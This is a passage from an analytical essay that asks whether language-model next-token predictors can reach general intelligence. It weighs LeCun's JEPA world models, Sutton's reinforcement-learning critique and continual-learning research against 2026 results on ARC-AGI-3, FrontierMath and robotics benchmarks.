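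The arm receives its goal as a photograph, such as one of its gripper holding a cup, and searches for a movement that would bring it closer. If the gripper has to move 10 cm to the right, the search could go like this:

1. The software samples possible movements at random, such as 5 cm to the left, or 2, 8 or 12 cm to the right.
2. The predictor works out what each would lead to, and the software compares the predictions with the encoded photograph. Moving 8 or 12 cm brings the gripper closest.
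3. The software samples new movements around the best ones, which here average 10 cm, and repeats the process.
4. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The real search considers 800 samples in each of ten rounds and takes 16 seconds per movement.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, and with NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts video. Each percentage for the system and for Octo covers 20 trials, and each for Cosmos covers ten trials in one laboratory.

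| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | Not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | Not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did well with much less robot data than Octo, which had learned from more than a million demonstrations before further training on the same robot. Planning each movement with Cosmos took four minutes, so an 18-step task would take over an hour, compared with about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. But Octo isn't built on a large language model, and Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so stronger rivals might have done better.

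In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems also planned only one movement ahead. To pick up an object and place it somewhere else, V-JEPA 2-AC needed two extra photographs of intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

They say longer plans are hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length and because the predictor's errors build up, as LeCun says they do in language models. The predictors in V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel are also autoregressive, although they produce vectors instead of tokens. A definition of AGI that excluded every autoregressive component would therefore exclude these systems too.

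LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It makes a complete plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier system that uses a large pretrained image encoder. On a simulated task of pushing a block into place, it beat both DINO-WM and PLDM, the closest earlier design. But DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both older systems did better at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world this simple has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

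They also tested what the model had learned about its simulated worlds. Simple probes could read the block's position from the model's vectors very accurately, and its angle fairly well. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, while a sudden change of colour had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is the selectivity that LeCun hopes for, since pushing a block depends on its position and not its colour. However, a robot that sorts ripe fruit from unripe would need the colour information that this model gave less weight.

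Researchers are already trying to extend these short horizons. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA, a stack of predictors in which the higher levels predict further into the future. The top level plans toward the final goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. These subgoals could replace the intermediate photographs that people supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) jointly trains a predictor and a component that proposes promising actions. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners, but on only 46.2% of long tasks, up from 10.9%.

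### LeCun's company and its rivals

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop these ideas at a new company, AMI Labs. He is its chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it. The company has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to HackerNoon's *World models are shaping the next frontier of AI*. In September 2026, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

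Investors have taken AMI's idea seriously enough to fund it, but the company has yet to show that its path is viable. Co-founder Michael Rabbat says AMI is still doing research, and it has disclosed no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle in May as support for JEPA's training target, but also as evidence that current models are brittle.

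Other researchers build world models that do generate pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes at a time, at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so it is autoregressive too. If a user paints a wall, walks away and comes back, the paint is usually still there, which requires some record of the scene. The physics can still be wrong even when the picture is convincing.

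In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a generative model to train an agent called Dreamer 4. It learned the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside its own predictions, never in the game. It was the first agent to find diamonds this way, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. Predicting images can therefore support long chains of actions, even if it wastes capacity on detail.

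A definition of AGI that requires a world model would also have to state whether the system must use that model when it acts or need only have learned from one. As Maes and colleagues explain, systems like Dreamer use the world model as a simulator during training, and the trained agent can then act without it. Similarly, an athlete who has practised a dive until it is automatic doesn't need to imagine it first.

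The two approaches are also becoming less distinct. In November 2026, researchers in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). People can compare the video with what really happens, which is difficult to do with the internal representation itself.

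Language models are also useful for robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a model trained on web text and images and learned to output robot movements as tokens. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had taught it that dinosaurs are extinct. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and it did very well for a system of its size. Lack of sensory input is therefore a good objection to a model trained only on text, but a token predictor can take in images and control a robot.

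### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks a model that only learned to imitate would be missing something even if it could see. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen if it acts. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because it doesn't change the world.

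When a model learns to give advice on fixing a leaking tap, pretraining compares its predicted words with what a plumber wrote. If the advice is wrong but typical of plumbers, the loss is low, and the advice is never tested on a real tap. Sutton says that such a model has no ground truth about what it should do. Patel objected that the next token is itself a fact that the model can get wrong. They were talking about different facts, because pretraining corrects a model about what people write but not about what its own actions would cause.

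Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, set out an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn over long streams of experience, act in richer ways than conversation allows, get rewards from the measurable effects of their actions, and reason in ways that people never taught them. They say a system trained to imitate the human thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in religious terms. To do better, it would have needed to make predictions, test them and revise them.

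They also criticise rewards that come from human raters. A rater can score a cake recipe by reading it, but only someone who eats the cake knows whether it is good. An agent that learns from such scores may never discover a strange recipe that tastes wonderful.

One reply is that companies no longer train models only to imitate. Reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, in the sense of a reward to maximise, and when a program it writes fails its tests, the model gets feedback that doesn't come from a human rater. Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained a recent model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting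 with a program that checks proofs.

The fact that developers choose these rewards doesn't by itself mean that the goals aren't the model's own. We didn't choose the hunger and curiosity that evolution gave us, and we still count as having goals. A better objection is that success is often hard to recognise. A business strategy may take years to fail, and nobody can rerun those years a thousand times.

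Imitation may also be the best way to begin. The small models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained to multiply seven-digit numbers never learned from reinforcement, because they never produced a correct solution to reward. In a later essay, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are limited but may have been necessary for civilisation to reach the next source of energy. Sutton's argument is persuasive against a model that only ever imitates, but weaker against using such a model as a starting point.

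### Does a language model act already?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think predicting and acting differ only in degree. They draw on active inference, the neuroscience theory that the brain always tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. It can do this by changing its prediction or by changing the world. If you expect to be holding a cup of coffee and aren't, you can revise the expectation or pick up the cup.

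On this view, training a language model resembles perception, because the model adjusts its predictions to fit the text it receives. Its outputs resemble actions, because people follow its advice, run its code and publish its words. But the model lacks a fast connection between the two. An animal sees the result of a movement at once, whereas the effects of a model's words may reach a later model only through new training data, perhaps a year afterward.

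Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways to close this loop, from the loosest to the tightest:

- Developers train the next model on web pages that include the current model's output.
- Developers train later versions on conversations with users.
- The model updates continuously from what it writes and how people respond.

They also point out that as a model generates text, its own words enter its context in the same form as everything else, so it may not clearly distinguish what it did from what happened to it. They compare this to delusions of control, in which a person feels that someone else is causing their movements. Separate markers for the user's text and the model's can reduce the confusion.

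Agents have since closed part of the loop between action and perception. If a coding agent's program crashes, the error message enters the context within seconds, and the agent can try something else. Sutton says imitation leaves out this sequence of acting and then perceiving the result. But the parameters don't change, so what the agent learned is normally lost with the context. Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter loops to make models more agentic, and even to lead them to change the world to fit their predictions. The second effect follows from the theory, but their paper doesn't test it on a model.

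### Learning that lasts

A deployed language model's parameters usually stay fixed, so anything new it learns has to fit into its context. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens. The 512,000-token context of K2-Horizon therefore holds about three such days of reading, whereas a person in a new job is still learning after three months.

Patel thinks this is the main reason language models haven't replaced more office workers. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note, sending the student away after a mistake, and giving the next student written instructions. No student will play well, however good the instructions become, because each has to start again. Hawkins also lists lasting learning among his requirements for an intelligent machine, and *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage because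 it lacks this ability.

The case of Henry Molaison counts against treating lasting learning as part of what intelligence is. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could hardly form new lasting memories of facts or events, though he kept some ability to learn movements. He could still hold a conversation and solve puzzles, he scored above average on an intelligence test, and nobody concluded that he had stopped being intelligent. Like a language model whose parameters are now fixed, he had already learned a great deal, in his case over 27 years of normal learning. Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, so his case much better supports the practical claim that a system without lasting learning will fail at many things people do.

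The simplest remedy is to have the harness keep notes or summarise old material. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address or the reason for a design decision, but less well for skills, because reading about how to ride a bicycle isn't the same as being able to ride one. It also depends on the model correctly predicting which details will matter later, because any left out of the summary are lost for good.

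Some newer models store earlier text in parameters that change as they read. *Titans* (2025), from Google, adds a small network that updates itself most when the text is surprising, and its developers report good results at finding information in more than 2 million tokens. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* describes a model that keeps training on next-token prediction while it reads. At 128,000 tokens, it runs 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention but is much worse at retrieving exact details. Similarly, people often remember what a book was about but forget its sentences.

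Changing the main parameters risks catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on unrelated questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they instead stored the facts in a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new material, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%.

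In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model on its own notes about what a passage implied. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions later without the passage. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it forgot earlier ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports less forgetting with another method, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is also given a worked example.

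These results make it hard to argue that a token predictor can't keep learning, since all of these models predict tokens. But they don't show that continual learning is solved, because the models were small and learned from short series of passages, facts or skills rather than from months of work in which old knowledge goes out of date and new skills build on earlier ones.

LeCun's current systems have the same gap. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder before they trained the robot's predictor, and LeWorldModel's parameters stay fixed while it plans, so neither learns from a failed grasp. Developers also have reasons unrelated to a model's design to keep it fixed. Millions of people may share one set of parameters, so what the model learns from one user could mislead others or reveal that user's private information to them. A company also can't be sure that its pre-release safety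 results still hold after the model has spent a month learning from users.

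## What the performance of systems built on language models shows

The claim that a machine needs a separate planner or world model to become generally intelligent is a prediction, so the results of recent systems can count for or against it. The most useful results come from unfamiliar problems, because a model can't have memorised the answers. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists entirely of such problems.

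### Games without instructions

The test contains 135 simple games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves and watching what happens. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level is

score = (human's moves ÷ AI's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so an AI that tries everything until something works will score badly. At launch, the human move count came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

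A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 represents a good human player rather than a typical one. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but François Chollet, who created the test, wrote on Hacker News that between two and eight of the ten people who saw each game completed it, and usually at least five. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

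When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a language model was only 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised its results in April, the best was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

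Some of this improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out later, so OpenAI had even more time to train on such games, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

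### How much of the score belongs to the predictor?

ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness:

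| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as the clearest sign that the harness was responsible for the gain. The result is strange because a model that isn't reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may explain it, but ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effect of compaction from that of preserved reasoning.

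TNW's headline is still an exaggeration. In July, OpenAI had tried the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 62.7% without those features, on a set of unpublished games on which Sol had scored lower than on the public ones. The model itself had improved a great deal, and the harness raised its score further.

The two features also contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI found that the official harness it tested in July deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest text once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A model that worked out on move 12 that a key opens only blue doors might have had to work it out again on move 13. A harness that keeps the reasoning is therefore closer to plain autoregressive generation than one that deletes it. Compaction is an addition to the model, but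 it mostly preserves the model's own work.

Chollet accepts settings like these if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Results with a hand-crafted harness support this distinction. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the understanding came mostly from the designers.

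Results are harder to classify when the model uses tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 almost perfectly completed 25 games when it could search files and run code. The company was testing its own product and used different games from those behind the official score of 30.16%, so the two scores aren't comparable. Ordinary programs did much of the computation, but the language model wrote them, producing 734 scripts in all.

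### World models in notes and code

Astra's notes are better evidence than its scores of whether it needed a world model. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In another game it listed, in order, the changes it would make to two moving parts.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. For a maze with guards, Astra started with a program that found routes. It then added one for combat, one that modelled the guards' patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it observed.

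LeCun had argued a few months earlier that language models can't do this kind of thing. In a June 2026 interview reported by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, he said that a system using a chain of thought only compares how much passages sound like good plans, not how the world would change if it carried them out. He also said that tools and reflection add abilities from outside without changing how the model learns about the world.

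Astra's maze programs are a counterexample to the first point, at least in a small world with fixed rules. They represented the state of the maze, predicted how it would change, and searched for a route. LeCun's second point may be true, but it matters less for practical necessity, which concerns whether a system can reach general ability, whichever part of it produces that ability. Astra's behaviour fits his view that planning requires a world model. It counts against the claim that engineers have to build that model as a separate module, because Astra wrote one itself when the task required it.

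This evidence covers a narrow range of problems. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. A short program can completely describe a maze's guards because they always follow their patrol, but nobody can write such a program for a crowded kitchen. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes Tier 4 as the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a test of original mathematics problems. A typical FrontierMath problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take several days. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026. OpenAI reported 98% for Astra in September, meaning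 it missed about one problem. The Chinese outlet QbitAI then reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

The rise from 38% to 98% exaggerates the improvement, because Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems in June and removed 7 others. Even a perfect mathematician would have lost marks on the faulty versions.

OpenAI also paid for the test and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. If it had trained on them, we would expect its models to do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch had kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of this, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The check doesn't cover Astra.

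LeCun can accept these results. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says that language models are good at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much less predictable. But a proof that nobody has written before isn't predictable in any ordinary sense. A better explanation may be that software can check many mathematical answers, so reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones.

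The results fit less well with his older argument that errors accumulate with every token. A FrontierMath problem can require a long chain of reasoning, in which one bad step can ruin the answer. Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python, so it has a chance to notice a mistake and try again. Its success is therefore evidence about a predictor with tools and a large token budget, much like the time horizons that METR measures for agents.

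### Robots, driving and the car wash

At the event in Seoul that The Korea Times covered in October 2026, LeCun said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training. He added that we have no fully autonomous "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, although any teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

This is a serious gap, and success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't close it. But the comparison with teenagers leaves out the years they have spent learning how objects and people move. A fairer comparison would treat those years the same way as a model's pretraining. ARC-AGI-3 does this in a limited way, since it counts only the moves a player makes in a new game, not earlier learning. By that measure, Astra learned faster than people. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many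 on average.

The gap is also a problem for LeCun's alternative. No JEPA system can drive everywhere a person can, and V-JEPA 2-AC usually failed even to grasp a box. If failure at physical tasks means that language models lack something essential, then every other design built so far lacks something essential too. The failures may instead be due to the difficulty of physical tasks, or to having far fewer recordings of robots than pages of text.

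LeCun told his interviewer in June that vision-language-action models, which adapt language models to control robots, had basically failed. 鉅亨網 supports this with *VLATest*, a 2025 study of seven such models, whose success rates fell sharply when the lighting or camera angle changed. These results are a good reason to doubt the seven models, but they don't show how well robots built on the language models of late 2026 would perform.

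Critics' favourite everyday example is a question about a car wash. When told that the car wash is 100 metres away and asked whether to walk, many language models have recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the person needs to bring the car. LeCun says they make this mistake because they have no internal model of physical cause and effect.

鉅亨網 doesn't name the models or give a success rate, so the newest ones may no longer make this mistake. A correct answer wouldn't prove much, because a question this famous soon appears in training data. A better test would use many new questions with the same structure, such as whether to post a parcel on the way to collect the box it has to go in. A model that kept failing these would be missing something that people find obvious, even if it did well at mathematics.

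### Forecasts that have come due

Both sides have made embarrassing forecasts. A fair comparison should include only forecasts about language models that we can already check, whichever side they favour. This excludes Chollet's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, which Afifi-Sabet repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. We can't check that claim because we can't observe what would have happened without OpenAI. The rule also excludes forecasts of AGI by 2030.

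One forecast that qualifies is a sceptical one from ARC Prize. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person. Astra disproved this about six months after the launch, as ARC Prize acknowledged.

An optimistic forecast was also wrong. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September 2025, people were still writing far more than 10% of the world's code.

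Extrapolating a trend worked better. In July 2026, Alberto Romero noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if they kept rising at the same rate. Scores reached the top in September with the Provider Adapter, but not with the Standard harness, for which EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported 62.7% in late October.

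Forecasters in prediction markets were right about the short term and probably too cautious about the longer term. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a market page from December 2025, lists related questions on which forecasters gave a 2–3% chance that an AI would score over 80% on FrontierMath in 2025 and a 55% chance that one would score over 85% before 2028. No AI scored over 80% in 2025, but Astra passed 85% on the hardest tier more than a year before the 2028 deadline.

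These cases are too few to show which side forecasts better. But they suggest that sceptics have been too confident that language models would keep failing particular tests, and that optimists have been too confident that success on tests would quickly change ordinary work.

In the June interview, LeCun forecast that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone, though he added that this didn't mean we would have a solution by then. The forecast is about what people will believe, so a low test score couldn't settle it. It would be reasonable to call it correct if the main AI companies said that larger and better-trained language models had stopped improving, since "everyone", taken literally, would let a single well-informed person who disagreed prove it wrong. The results from July to September made such statements from the companies less likely, but a few months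 remain.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

Before these results, many researchers already doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

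The survey question doesn't mention language models, although people often cite the result as a verdict on them. Respondents might have answered "unlikely" because they thought a language model needed only a better memory, or because they thought neural networks were a dead end. They weren't a random sample of AI researchers, and they answered in early 2025, before any of the results above.

People often conclude from the majority's view that AGI must be far off. Scott Alexander disputes this inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so we should expect an advance of the same size in about nine more years. We should expect one as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in about 16 years.

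The chance of an earlier breakthrough is substantial. A simple formula for the law reproduces his numbers:

chance of a new paradigm within t years = t / (T + t)

Here T is the number of years since the last one. If T is 9, the chance within three years is 25%, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25. If T is 16, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

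He thinks the real wait could be shorter. There are more AI researchers than ever, and AI systems will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers to test a promising idea at full scale. He also expects a new paradigm to take over wherever language models stop improving, so progress might continue at roughly the same rate.

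This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm means we have decades. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as large as deep learning will take more than 48. The results also depend on what we count as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chain of thought, from 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, from 1967. The formula gives a 25% chance of an advance comparable to chain of thought within eight months, and of one comparable to the multi-layer perceptron within about 20 years.

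An advance as important as the transformer might also fail to provide what AGI requires. If AGI requires both continual learning and the ability to plan in the physical world, researchers may need two breakthroughs. The argument therefore supports wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive more than it supports an early date.

### Why each side can claim the same results

Astra's results are harder to interpret because whether it counts as a pure next-token predictor depends on what "pure" means. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a critic can say that prediction alone didn't produce its abilities and that the companies have quietly accepted the need for something more. A supporter can answer that Astra presumably still writes one token at a time, which critics said would hold it back. People can disagree about the harness in the same way, since one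 person may see saved reasoning as a memory module and another as a longer prompt.

Controlled comparisons could distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could test Astra's pretrained model in the same harness before any reinforcement learning, which would show how much prediction achieved by itself. It could also train a diffusion model of the same size in the same way. If the diffusion model did equally well, writing from left to right would neither help nor seriously hinder a model. A JEPA planner that learned the games in fewer moves than Astra would be good evidence for LeCun's view. No laboratory has published any of these comparisons for a leading model.

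The tests also don't show that Astra has general ability, so they can't refute the claim that general ability requires a particular structure. EconoTimes says the scores don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

A defender of practical necessity can always respond to a new success by pointing to a task that remains unsolved. The claim is much more informative if its defender says in advance which task a system built on a language model will fail, and what counts as such a system. LeCun has partly done this by naming driving. If a car controlled by a token predictor learned to drive anywhere after a few hours of practice, he could still say that the predictor must have formed a world model during training, but he would have to give up the claim that engineers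 need to design one.
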